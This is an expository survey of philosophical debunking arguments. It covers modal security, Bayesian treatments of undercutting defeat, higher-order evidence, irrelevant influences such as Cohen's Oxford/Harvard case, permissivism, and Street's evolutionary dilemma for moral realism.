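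Suppose that Smith knows about the isotope and then learns that the clock had in fact frozen. The news undermines her belief, even though she was already sure that it was unsafe and insensitive. Bogardus and Perrin add a second isotope that might restart the clock, and adjust the odds so that the news makes the belief no less safe. A defender of modal security could reply that Smith has learned that her method was reading a frozen clock, which is worse than reading a working one. This reply also depends on how we describe the method.

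Clarke-Doane and Baras suspect that people find a missing explanatory connection damaging because it is usually a sign of unreliability. If someone hallucinates a glass of water, the water does not explain their belief, and beliefs formed that way are usually false. Clarke-Doane and Baras think such a connection matters little in itself. A logical truth follows from any explanation of why someone believes it, but someone who accepts it from an authority who decided by tossing a coin could easily have been wrong.

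### Losing the assurance of safety

The phrase "reason to doubt" can mean a reason to think that a belief is not safe or sensitive, or just the loss of one's reason to think that it is safe or sensitive. In *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, Korman and Locke (2023) argue that the Modal Security thesis is false on the first, stronger reading and harmless to debunkers on the second.

One objection to the stronger reading is adapted from a case that Clarke-Doane and Baras raised themselves. Abe tells Norma that worms are insects, and she believes him because Ben vouches for him. Then Cas, whom she has excellent reason to trust, tells her that Ben is untrustworthy. Norma should give up her belief about worms, even though she has only lost her reason to think Abe is reliable and has not gained any reason to think he is unreliable.

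Clarke-Doane and Baras revised their thesis to allow for such cases, so that evidence can also undermine a belief by undermining the person's further belief that it is safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke reply that debunking arguments can then work in this way. A mother's reasons for thinking that her belief about feeding her children is safe include the claim that feeding them is good. If learning where her moral beliefs came from undermines that claim, it also undermines her belief that the original belief is safe. Korman and Locke call this defeat trickling up.

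In an earlier paper, Clarke-Doane asked how information could oblige us to give up beliefs without threatening our judgment that they were almost bound to be true. Korman and Locke answer that the information does threaten this judgment, by taking away our reasons for it. Fred can say that he was bound to be right only if he assumes that the theorem is true, and his only reason for thinking so was the word of Fermat's descendants. Modal security therefore cannot rule out that the origins of moral beliefs undermine them, though this does not show that they do.

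## How far confidence should fall

We can use explanation, sensitivity and safety to decide whether a discovery about a belief's origin undermines the belief, but not to decide how much less confident the person should become. On a third proposal, we work out how much by comparing how probable the person's evidence would be if the belief were true with how probable it would be if the belief were false.

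### Bayes's rule

The proposal comes from Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of confidence as probabilities. Its central rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, states how new evidence should change them. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who is 80% confident of a claim gives it odds of 4 to 1. In this form, the rule is:

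odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* illustrates the rule with a medical test. A doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The test comes out positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 30% of people who do not, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3. After a positive result the odds are 3 to 4, so the doctor should be about 43% confident that the patient has the disease. The result is evidence of the disease, although the patient still probably does not have it.

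### The fuel gauge

White uses the example of a fuel gauge that is stuck at Full. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver thinks the tank is as likely to be full as not (odds of 1 to 1), and that a working gauge is right 95% of the time. Such a gauge reads Full with probability 95% if the tank is full and 5% if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19. A reading of Full raises her odds to 19 to 1, so she should be 95% confident that the tank is full.

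Then a mechanic tells her that the gauge is stuck at Full. A stuck gauge reads Full whether or not the tank is full, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds are 1 to 1 again, so her confidence should return to 50%.

Now suppose the mechanic only warned her, before she looked, that there was an even chance the gauge was stuck. If the tank is full, the probability of a Full reading is 100% with a stuck gauge and 95% with a working one, which averages 97.5%. If the tank is not full, the probabilities are 100% and 5%, which average 52.5%. The likelihood ratio is 97.5 divided by 52.5, or about 1.86. The odds are then 1.86 to 1, so she should be 65% confident that the tank is full.

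The driver's confidence should fall below 72.5%, the midpoint between 95% and 50%, because a reading of Full is itself a reason to suspect the gauge. A stuck gauge always reads Full, while a working one had only an even chance of doing so, given what the driver knew about the tank. The reading therefore raises the probability that the gauge is stuck from one half to two thirds. If the possible fault instead made the gauge point to Full or Empty at random, the reading would not change the probability of a fault, and 72.5% would be correct. Yeo similarly concludes that debunking arguments based on sensitivity affect confidence more than those based on safety.

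Even a slight suspicion can matter when the evidence was strong. With a one-in-ten chance that the gauge is stuck, the driver should be only about 87% confident that the tank is full, because the probability of seeing Full when it is not has nearly tripled, from 5% to 14.5%.

### What is left

The driver with the stuck gauge returns to 50% only because the rest of her evidence supported 50%. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, gives the example of someone who looks at a wall that appears red and then learns that their color vision does no better than chance. Their confidence that the wall is red should return to what it was before they looked, whether that was 80% or 40%.

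Yeo thinks debunkers often overlook that they are entitled to conclude only that people should lower their confidence by some amount, not that people should lower it below some threshold or become agnostic. How much someone should lower it depends partly on how much weight they gave to the discredited evidence. For example, a driver who never looked at the gauge has no reason to become less confident when she learns that it is stuck.

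A belief with several supports loses only the support that the discovery affects. Suppose the driver also remembers filling the tank yesterday, and that she is four times as likely to have this memory if the tank is full. Together with a working gauge, the memory gives odds of 76 to 1, or about 99%. Without the gauge, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. But we can multiply the two likelihood ratios only if the memory and the gauge go wrong independently. A second fuel display connected to the same sensor would add nothing to the first, and a fault in the sensor would discredit both.

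Some people have held a belief since childhood and were never undecided about it, so they seem to have no earlier state to go back to. Yeo borrows a solution from the philosopher Marc Lange, who treats the calculation as an argument for a person's present confidence rather than a history of it. A forecaster who wants to defend her 80% confidence in rain starts with probabilities that other people will grant her, adds the barometer reading and the rest of her evidence one piece at a time, and checks that she arrives at 80%. If the barometer turns out to be broken, she leaves out that step and works out how much confidence the remaining steps support.

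This solution requires an agreed starting point. Yeo suggests that a moral claim could start at 50%, on the principle that possibilities should get equal probability when no evidence favors any of them. People who disagree about morality or religion may not accept 50% as the starting point for their opponents' claims. They could agree about how much a discovery weakens a piece of evidence and still disagree about how confident anyone should be without that evidence.

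### A general criterion

Bourget and Mendelovici build an account of debunking on the same comparison. They argue that we debunk a person's justification for a belief if and only if she learns that the justification is no more likely to be true if the belief is true than if the belief is false. They use "justification" to mean the claim she relies on. Carlos, for example, relied on the claim that Alice gave Bob an A, which she was certain to do whether or not Bob was a good student.

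Evidence for a belief makes the belief more probable, which by Bayes's rule requires a likelihood ratio above 1. Someone who learns that a justification lacks such a ratio therefore learns that it isn't evidence for the belief. On this account, the belief itself is debunked only when the person has no source of justification left. Gabby still has one, having seen plenty of Gala apples.

Bourget and Mendelovici also describe a man called Ken, who wakes up after a party without knowing whether he is in Los Angeles or Barbie Land. He dimly sees someone in a judge's robe and, being sexist, concludes that it is a man. Then he hears somebody call the person "Judge Ken", which he knows is the name of the only male judge in Barbie Land. He now knows where he is, and nearly all the judges there are women, so the robe is no longer a reason to think that he is looking at a man. He should still keep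 the belief, because the name is an excellent reason for it. A test based on explanation fails to detect that he has lost a reason, because a male judge does explain why he saw a robe.

In another of their cases, each step of an argument still holds but the argument as a whole fails. Ariadne learns that Vera got an A+ in Fred's class and infers that Vera is a good student, and so will get into a certain graduate program. Ariadne then learns that Fred has a say in the program's admissions and tends to block his best students. The grade is still evidence that Vera is a good student, and good students still have an advantage in admissions, but the grade is no longer evidence that Vera will get in. Bourget and Mendelovici therefore extend their criterion to chains of reasoning, which also fail if the person learns that an earlier step is not evidence for a later one.

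The cases so far involve justifications that lose all their force. McGrath points out in *Undercutting Defeat* that defeat can also just reduce the support a justification provides. Bourget and Mendelovici likewise prefer to say that debunking comes in degrees, though they explain how to adapt their criterion for someone who thinks that weak evidence provides no justification at all. The driver who thought there was an even chance that the gauge was stuck had a likelihood ratio of 1.86 instead of 19, so she could still give the reading a little weight.

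The criterion also avoids the trouble that necessary truths caused for sensitivity. Lois, whose intuition about Goldbach's conjecture came from a hypnotist, does not have to imagine what would have happened if the conjecture had been false. She is unsure whether it is true, and she can see that a hypnotist who tossed a coin was equally likely to give her the intuition either way. Yeo makes a similar point about moral truths. Even if they are necessary, people are uncertain about them, and probabilities can represent that uncertainty. (Bayesians have to relax their theory to allow for uncertainty about logic and mathematics, since an ideal Bayesian reasoner is certain of every logical truth.)

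The criterion is not specifically about minds. Carlos, for example, learned a fact about Alice's grading. Bourget and Mendelovici conclude that debunking requires no special principle about one's own beliefs, and that a belief's origin matters only if it reveals something about how well the person's reasons indicate the truth. They think debunking seems special because the best-known arguments challenge moral intuitions and perceptual experiences, which people trust without having further reasons. A person's only justification for such a state may be that they are in it, so the debunker has to discuss their mind. These examples would look the same whether or not there was a special principle, so by the criterion they are no evidence for one.

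### One's own belief as evidence

White objects that people do not normally treat their own beliefs as evidence. Someone who notices that she believes a claim does not become more confident in it, and she should not. Suppose the history books Ann has read make her 95% confident that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and she is right about such matters 95% of the time. If she treated her belief as further evidence, it would have a likelihood ratio of 19, and her odds would rise from 19:1 to 361:1 because she had counted the same books twice.

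If Ann's belief was never part of her evidence, it is unclear how she could lose evidence by learning that her beliefs are unreliable. The gauge is a better model for someone who has not read the histories and takes Ann's word. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), White calls this treating another person as a thermometer and explores the difficulties of treating oneself the same way. One difficulty is that a person apparently could not trust her own convictions over someone else's without a prior reason.

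People risk counting evidence twice only if they have already counted it once. Many people who are sure that Napoleon lost cannot remember how they learned it. They can reasonably take their conviction as a sign that they once had good evidence, but not after discovering that it came from a pill. The comparison with a gauge fits this case well. Yeo suggests that some moral beliefs may be similar, because people accept them from others on the assumption that somebody has a good argument for them. Lasonen Aarnio argues more generally that people do not have perfect access to their own states of mind, so learning that one is confident of something can be evidence about whether it is true.

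Yeo's main answer is to treat intuitions, rather than beliefs, as the evidence. A person can have the intuition that a claim is true while giving the claim little credence, so she can count the intuition as evidence without counting her belief. In Yeo's illustration, a person starts out 50% confident in a moral claim, and she has a 90% chance of having the intuition if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. Having the intuition should make her 90% confident. If a debunker shows that she was just as likely to have the intuition whether or not the claim was true, she should return to 50%.

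### Reasoning without enough oxygen

White is harder to answer when the bad news concerns a person's reasoning. Schoenfield discusses a case, adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a pilot is flying from London to Philadelphia. Her employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles instead, and at first she thinks the chances are even. She reads the dials, works out that she has enough, and becomes confident. Ground control then tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, and that pilots in this condition do no better than chance at such reasoning. Ground control is mistaken and her reasoning was sound, but she has good reason to believe the message. Many philosophers think that her confidence should return to about 50%.

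Unlike the driver, the pilot has no reason to distrust her instruments. The dials indicate her fuel level as reliably as before, so the likelihood ratio of the readings has not changed. She can no longer be sure that she interpreted the readings correctly, but she has not learned that they are no evidence that she has enough fuel. By Bourget and Mendelovici's criterion, the message therefore does not completely debunk her justification, though they allow that such news may weaken a justification. If she should nonetheless go back to 50%, that is a problem for their claim that the same principle covers every case.

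Schoenfield shows that treating the pilot's conclusion as the reading creates a problem if the conclusion is about what the dials support. On this proposal, a pilot who does no better than chance is equally likely to reach that conclusion whether or not it is correct, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should return to her initial confidence. But the conclusion has to move her from being undecided about what the dials support to being confident. If it was rational for her to be undecided, the dials alone did not make it rational to expect either enough fuel or too little. Her conclusion that they support having enough would then be false, and she could not sensibly reach it if she understood this.

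Schoenfield sketches a solution that distinguishes the answers a person can give at once from those she would give after careful thought. The pilot cannot immediately say what the readings mean. Normally she would trust whatever she concluded on reflection, much as she would trust an expert. When she hears about the hypoxia, she stops trusting her reflection and becomes undecided again. This is a model of people with limited abilities, since an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have worked out the significance of every possible reading before takeoff.

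White is right that a conclusion adds nothing to the evidence behind it. But people cannot keep all their evidence and every step of their reasoning in mind, so they rely on their conclusions to indicate what the evidence supports. What they learn about their reasoning can make those conclusions less trustworthy, though they usually cannot calculate by how much. *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (Christensen 2016) mentions lack of sleep, alcohol, emotional ties and implicit bias as familiar influences on how reliably people think. Hardly anyone knows how often these lead them to a wrong answer on a particular question.

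Sometimes the person can check their reasoning. If the pilot puts on an oxygen mask and repeats the calculation, it no longer matters what state she was in the first time. But if an emotional tie or a bias distorted someone's reasoning, it will probably distort the second attempt too.

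## Upbringing and the need for independent reasons

An upbringing can distort a person's reasoning in ways that are hard to check later, because it shapes which arguments seem convincing as well as what the person believes. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a working-class communist family in Montreal in the 1940s. In his 1996 Gifford Lectures, he said he still held the belief in equality he had learned growing up and could not escape it. He wanted to know how people manage to keep believing what they were raised to believe once they know that their upbringing is the reason they believe it. He illustrated the problem with identical twins who are separated at birth and meet twenty years later. One was raised as a Presbyterian and is still devout, while the other was raised in a different tradition.

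### Oxford and Harvard

Cohen also gave an example from his own education, a less charged subject than political and religious convictions. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) recounts that in 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim, because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later realized that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew all the same arguments.

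*The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives "Ophthalmologists are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, one we can apparently know to be true just by knowing what the words mean. Whether ophthalmologists are ill-humored is a synthetic matter, because we also have to know something about the world to find out. Quine, who taught at Harvard, doubted that there is a real distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences.

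Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford. This disturbed him, since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. Vavova calls such a factor an irrelevant influence, meaning one that helped produce a belief but does not bear on whether it is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Being born in San Francisco may have influenced Elise's views on gay rights without being evidence for them, but it is excellent evidence about where she was born.

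Cohen worried about whether his belief was rational, and Boot notes in *Paradoxes of Conviction* that he was not questioning whether such beliefs are true. A reviewer in the New Left Review found the charge of irrationality strained, because few people would call their own beliefs irrational just because a case they have not yet heard might be equally strong. Cohen, though, had heard the case for the other side. If Oxford had only introduced him to good arguments, its influence would have been as harmless as that of the clerk who drew the juror's name. But Harvard's students had the same arguments, so Oxford seems to have affected how good the arguments looked to him.

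It is hard to know when an irrelevant influence on a belief undermines it. Every belief has some such influence in its history, so if all of them undermined beliefs, hardly any beliefs would survive. But if none did, a person could dismiss the news that somebody had brainwashed them. Cohen himself suggested setting these "morose meanderings" aside.

### Disagreement

White thinks Cohen's worry is really about disagreement. He compares the actual situation, in which philosophers' opinions tend to match those of their school, with one in which the same opinions are spread at random. In the second situation, about as many philosophers accept the distinction as reject it, but we cannot predict someone's side from where they studied. Cohen would still face many able people who had considered the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion, which seems just as good a reason for doubt. White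 concludes that learning about the school's influence adds nothing to this reason.

White also considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students there would have rejected the distinction. He grants that this would undermine Cohen's belief. But Cohen's reason might be that Harvard's professors reject the distinction and have persuasive arguments, in which case he is again worrying about disagreement.

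Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a similar view and argues that it can overcome two obstacles. Some troubling cases seem to involve no disagreement, and if disagreement is what matters, it is unclear why anyone should care that a belief came from an arbitrary feature of their background. As he notes, disagreement can be missing for arbitrary reasons, which makes the first obstacle look less serious. Suppose that Harvard had closed its graduate program for lack of money. Cohen would then have met fewer opponents, but Harvard's finances are no evidence about the analytic/synthetic distinction, so having fewer opponents should not reassure him.

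Vavova agrees that such missing disagreement can be evidence of error, but not that it explains every troubling influence. Even if every case of irrelevant influence involves some possible disagreement, this would only be a correlation. She thinks disagreement and irrelevant influence are two kinds of evidence, often of different errors. When two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably made a slip. Learning that an influence shaped a belief more often suggests something systematic, such as bias or indoctrination. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would dissent, but this would hardly make their beliefs more trustworthy. Similarly, evolution might have stopped at slugs, leaving no one to disagree with us, yet we could still worry about how evolution has affected our thinking.

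White's comparison also leaves out whether the students formed their opinions independently. If students tend to adopt their teachers' views, then fifty Oxford students who accept the distinction provide much less evidence than fifty people who made up their minds separately, like fuel displays connected to the same sensor. The same is true of fifty Harvard students who reject it. So when Cohen discovers that opinions follow the school, he should give less weight to the numbers on both sides, which he could not have known to do from the numbers alone.

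### Counting oneself lucky

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people in Cohen's position have nothing to worry about. If they have good reasons for their belief, those reasons are just as good after they learn about their upbringing, and they can "count it as a piece of luck" that their upbringing inclined them toward what the evidence supports. Cohen saw that if he kept his belief, he would have to say something like this, that he had been lucky to end up on the right side.

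White's cases Coin in the Head and Lucky Russell help test this reply because the luck in them is a definite matter of chance. Suppose a device in a student's brain tosses a coin whenever she considers a difficult question, and the toss determines which answer will seem to her to have the better arguments. She considers a question, becomes 95% confident that the answer is yes, and then learns about the device. It would be absurd for her to reason that, because the answer is yes and she believes it is yes, the coin must have landed the right way.

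An argument about repeated bets suggests what is wrong with this. Someone who is 95% confident should regard risking $19 to win $1 as a fair bet. If the student makes this bet on a hundred such questions, with a new coin toss for each, she will be right on about fifty, winning about $50 and losing about $950. To keep betting this way, she would have to believe that the coin toss had led her to the truth a hundred times in a row.

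Suppose that a single coin toss at birth decided whether Bertrand Russell would have a superb mind for logic or a hopeless one, and that he got the superb one. He too was lucky, but it would be strange if learning this as an adult obliged him to give up his theorems. White doubts that the argument from betting settles such matters, and it does not settle this one. Chance intervened only once, in Russell's favor, so he would win most of his bets. If a thousand people owed their minds to such a toss, the half with hopeless minds might lose so much that the group as a whole lost money. But that gives Russell a reason to stop betting only if he may not use his own reasoning to work out which half he is in, and Dworkin and his critics disagree about whether he may.

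Russell's confidence also seems reasonable partly because other logicians have checked his proofs, so he is not relying only on his own impression of them. If he lacked this evidence, and people with hopeless minds were just as pleased with their proofs, it would be much less clear that he could ignore the news about the toss.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, describes a case without such outside evidence. A student solves a logic problem and then learns that her teacher tossed a coin and, if it landed tails, put a drug in her coffee. People who take the drug nearly always get such problems wrong. Schoenfield thinks the student should clearly become less confident, though she notes that White may disagree if the student's answer was correct. Vavova rejects Dworkin's position because it would allow people to ignore any evidence of their own error that is not also evidence about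 the question itself. On his position, someone who wrongly believes that Portland is the capital of Maine could learn that a hypnotist had planted the belief and still have no reason to doubt it. Dworkin accepted consequences of this sort, but they are a serious drawback of his reply.

### The priming experiment

Vavova develops her own view with a thought experiment. A woman who knows nothing about pet therapy takes part in a study. The experimenters show her a video and then some data on whether animals help chronically ill elderly patients. She finds the data so convincing that she takes home a puppy for her grandmother. The experimenters then email her to explain that they were really studying subliminal cues. Half of the subjects saw a video with hidden cues that primed them to interpret the data in a particular way. All of these subjects came to believe what the cues suggested and thought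 that the data gave them compelling grounds. The experimenters cannot tell her which group she was in.

She cannot reasonably reply that because pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have been lucky enough to avoid the cues. Yet one of the experimenters could reasonably say "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" The experimenter knows that somebody might have secretly primed them but has no particular reason to think so, whereas the woman has learned that there is a 50% chance she was primed. Vavova draws the same distinction between a friend who merely remarks that we might all be brains in vats and one who gives you evidence that something is wrong by confessing that they tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put you in one.

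Vavova therefore proposes that a person with good independent reason to think she is mistaken about something must adjust her confidence to match the strength of that reason, as far as she can. "Mistaken" here includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments that led to it. When the woman considers how likely she is to have misread the data, she has to set aside her belief that pet therapy works and the data that convinced her. She may still use what she learned about the experiment from the email and anything she knows about how well people interpret data when nobody interferes.

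Suppose that, before she saw the data, pet therapy was as likely as not to be effective, and that her judgment is 90% reliable if the video did not prime her and 50% reliable if it did. Since there is an even chance of each, her overall reliability is 70%, the average of the two, and she should be 70% confident that pet therapy works. If the chance that she was in the primed group were 30%, she should be 78% confident, and if it were 70%, she should be 62% confident.

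These figures assume she does not know which conclusion the cues favored. If she learns that they favored pet therapy, her conclusion becomes a reason to suspect that the video primed her, just as a reading of Full was a reason to suspect that the gauge was stuck. By the same calculation, the probability that she was in the primed group rises to two thirds, and her confidence should fall to about 63%. If she learns that the cues favored the opposite conclusion, they cannot have worked on her, because all the primed subjects believed what the cues suggested. She can then return to 90%, and she has an independent reason to say that she was lucky.

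### Applying the principle to Cohen

Oxford was not obviously like the video, but Vavova imagines a version of the story in which it might have been. The two universities hire two chefs, one of whom puts antidepressants on the food to cheer up the academics. The side effects include fixed false beliefs. A coin toss decides which chef goes where. Cohen would then know that there was a 50% chance he had been doing philosophy while taking the drug, so he should become less confident.

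In reality Cohen had no evidence of drugs, but he thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, and his years at Oxford did not change his mind. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one of the two schools was leading its students into error, and Cohen had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova concludes that he should revise his belief. To keep it, he would have to reason that Harvard must be worse than he had thought, because it would have taught him to reject a sound distinction. That reasoning relies on the belief he is supposed to set aside.

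This argument depends on the disagreement between the schools. If both had taught the distinction, Cohen could not have inferred that one of them was misleading its students. Mogensen's view therefore fits Cohen's case fairly well, but it fits the priming experiment less well, because the woman has reason to worry before she hears what any other subject concluded.

Cohen could have kept his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction if he had known, for example, that Harvard's students were more likely than Oxford's to follow their teacher regardless of the arguments. This would be so if students tend to be swayed by charismatic teachers, and Quine was charismatic while A. J. Ayer, a leading Oxford defender of the distinction, was dull. Vavova allows Cohen to use this fact even if he learned about the effect of charisma in a psychology class that he took only because he went to Oxford.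 The fact is independent in the relevant sense because it does not rest on the distinction or on the arguments for it.

White distrusts demands for independence because they could lead to general skepticism. If people could trust their reasoning only when they had independent assurance that it was reliable, they could never rule out being brains in vats, since any evidence they used would also be in doubt. He concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their own reasoning without such assurance. Vavova replies that her principle does not require this assurance. A person has to revise a belief when she has an independent reason to think that she is unreliable, but not merely because she lacks one to think that she is reliable.

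The difference is clearest in her example of a Cohen whose beliefs form an upside-down pyramid, with the analytic/synthetic distinction at the bottom supporting everything else. If he sets the distinction aside, he has nothing left with which to assess his reliability. The stricter rule would tell him to give up the belief, while Vavova's principle allows him to keep it. (The same question arises when a critic challenges all of someone's moral beliefs at once.)

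### More than one rational answer

According to permissivism, the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational conclusion, so it may be that neither school taught its students to reason badly. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that any body of evidence permits only one rational attitude toward a given claim. Schoenfield defends permissivism partly with examples from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, such as paleontologists who study the same evidence and disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. She also thinks uniqueness requires too much of rationality. It implies, for example, that there is an exact number of black ravens a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black.

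On her version of permissivism, what it is rational for a person to believe depends partly on their epistemic standards, which are roughly their ways of weighing evidence. If one scientist cares more about simplicity and another about explanatory power, the same data may rationally lead them to different theories. Neither has to see their own conclusion as arbitrary, because each thinks their own standards are more likely to lead to the truth.

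Schoenfield applies this to someone who grew up in a religious community and believes in God because of arguments they have considered at length. They learn that if they had grown up elsewhere, they would have rejected the same arguments and become an atheist. She assumes that both conclusions are rational given the evidence. On that assumption, the two communities teach different sets of rational standards, and the believer would have reached a rational belief either way. Unlike the student who may have drunk the drugged coffee, the believer has no reason to suspect that they reasoned badly.

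People whose religious belief comes from their upbringing do have reason to think it might be false. If they set aside all their reasoning about religion, they cannot say why their own community's standards should be the ones that lead to the truth. But Schoenfield argues that this lack of independent reasons cannot be what matters. She imagines a perfectly rational man who goes into a cave, thinks about God without any outside influence, and comes to believe. He knows that he could have rationally come to the opposite conclusion. If he sets aside the reasoning that led to his belief, he too has no grounds for thinking he is more likely to be right than wrong. A principle that required the believer to give up their faith for this reason would require the man in the cave to do the same, although nothing irrelevant influenced him. If permissivism is true, it must be possible for him to keep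 his belief.

Cohen may have more reason to worry than the believer does. He formed his view about the distinction as an adult, when he already had settled standards for weighing arguments. His Oxford education might have led him to a conclusion that conflicts with those standards. Accepting it would then be irrational for him, even if someone with different standards could rationally accept it. Schoenfield thinks such a conflict is less likely with beliefs from early childhood, because people build many of their other beliefs around them.

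White objects to permissivism with the case of a student who has not yet decided whether to accept the distinction. The student knows that going to Oxford will lead them to accept it, going to Harvard will lead them to reject it, and either belief will be rational. Then Oxford offers the student a place and Harvard does not. If people should adopt now whatever opinion they know they will rationally hold later, with at least as much information, the student should start believing in the distinction as soon as the offer arrives, which would be crazy. Schoenfield replies that people should defer to their future selves only if they will still have the same standards. An atheist who thinks that theism is equally rational may still refuse to defer to a priest about miracles, even though the priest knows far more about the Bible.

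On her view, people can keep a belief in this way only if they regard the opposing belief as equally rational, which many would find hard to accept. A devout person who thinks that atheists are irrational, or an atheist who thinks the same of believers, cannot use this defense. Walker, in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, argues that in many philosophical disputes permissivism does not let us regard both sides as rationally faultless, although letting us do so is supposed to be one of its attractions.

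Vavova responds that permissivism at most reduces the ways people can get evidence of their own error. Bias, poor memory or wishful thinking can lead someone to violate their own standards, and learning about an influence can be evidence that this has happened. Only an extreme permissivist, who thinks no belief is ever irrational, could rule this out. Schoenfield can agree that people can get this kind of evidence, since she explains Cohen's worry in the same way. They seem to differ about a person who has good evidence that an influence left their reasoning intact but gave them standards that may not lead to the truth. Vavova includes inaccuracy among the mistakes that can require someone to revise a belief, whereas Schoenfield thinks the person may keep the belief in permissive cases.

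The man in the cave is a difficult case for Vavova's principle. When he sets his reasoning aside, he finds that he was as likely to end up wrong as right. This might be a good reason to think that he is mistaken, or it might only mean that he has no independent reason to think that he is right. Her principle requires him to revise his belief only if the first is true. When the odds are known, as in the priming experiment, the person clearly has a positive reason for doubt. This is less clear when the even odds come only from setting aside everything that could favor one answer.

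### What counts as independent

Vavova acknowledges that philosophers still have to explain what makes a reason independent and how to set aside reasons that aren't. Schoenfield points out that a person can often go back to what they thought before they considered the question. This works for the woman in the priming experiment, who had no opinion about pet therapy the day before. But people who have believed in God or equality since childhood would have to imagine being undecided.

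They would also have to decide how much else to set aside. Many philosophers once hoped to show that mathematics and logic are analytic. If Cohen had accepted such a theory of mathematics, he could hardly use it to show that Oxford had taught him well, because the theory depends on the analytic/synthetic distinction. Nor could he argue that Oxford's philosophers were better judges of the distinction because they understood meaning better, if his evidence for their understanding was that they accepted it. But he might also have thought Oxford was better because its tutors criticized students' essays every week. That reason seems independent, unless he valued such criticism because it had led him to conclusions like the one in dispute.

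A person who sets aside too much has nothing left to reason with. In an interview with 3:16 AM, the philosopher David Christensen considered someone who gets excellent evidence of having taken a drug that causes wildly inaccurate beliefs about everything, including how to avoid those errors. He admitted that he did not know how such a person should respond.

Vavova's principle also has awkward results in less extreme cases. Two people might grow up with the same political doctrine. One treats it as one opinion among many, while the other comes to use it to judge history, economics and other people's honesty. Only the first can easily set the doctrine aside and ask whether their upbringing misled them. By Vavova's principle, the second may have less reason to revise the doctrine, because so few of their beliefs are independent of it.

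## Evolution and moral belief

People with different upbringings can compare their beliefs. But if evolution distorted moral belief, it presumably distorted everyone's, along with any belief a person might use to check for the distortion. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, developed this worry into the most studied debunking argument. Joyce, who devised the Napoleon pill, published his own version the same year and drew a different conclusion.

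### Street's dilemma

Street argues against realism about value, which includes moral realism but also covers truths about what is good for a person or what people have reason to do. For example, a realist can say that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it and would still approve after any amount of reflection.

Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgments people make. A creature that took the danger of an action as a reason to do it would soon die without passing on its values. In every culture, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. People could have judged that a favor is a reason to harm whoever did it, but that view is not widespread anywhere. Biologists can explain this pattern, since helping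 relatives spreads genes that the helper shares, and helping those who reciprocate brings benefits later. Chimpanzees also seem to feel somewhat inclined to help others who have groomed them or shared food, which suggests that such tendencies are older than language.

Street thinks natural selection influenced moral beliefs indirectly. Whether someone accepts the statement "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends much more on culture than on genes. But selection could act on cruder tendencies, like the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks, and these tendencies then shaped people's moral judgments. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, males might often have felt called upon to kill other males' offspring, and people's moral beliefs would probably be very different, even after careful reflection.

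Realists have to say how natural selection's influence on our evaluative judgments is related to the moral truth. If they say there is no relation, then most of these judgments are probably wrong, because there are so many possible values that it would take extraordinary luck to end up with the true ones. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist may hope that centuries of reflection have corrected the errors. But people can only test their values against other values they hold, and Street argues that if selection contaminated all of these values, reflection just checks some contaminated judgments against others.

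Realists could instead say that natural selection favored ancestors who could grasp evaluative truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. On the rival adaptive link account, evaluative judgments helped our ancestors by prompting useful responses to their circumstances, as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. For example, parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because that thought led them to provide care, whether or not it was true.

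Street gives three reasons to prefer the adaptive link account to the tracking account. It is simpler, because it does not need independent evaluative truths. It is also clearer, because we can easily see how noticing a predator helps an animal survive, but not how noticing a moral fact would help if moral facts cause nothing. Finally, it explains more. People everywhere tend to favor their own group over outsiders, which many now think is wrong. If it is wrong, the tracking account cannot explain the tendency as the recognition of a moral truth, but the adaptive link account can explain it by how it would have helped our ancestors. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that all three objections to the tracking account are flawed and that realists can therefore keep it.

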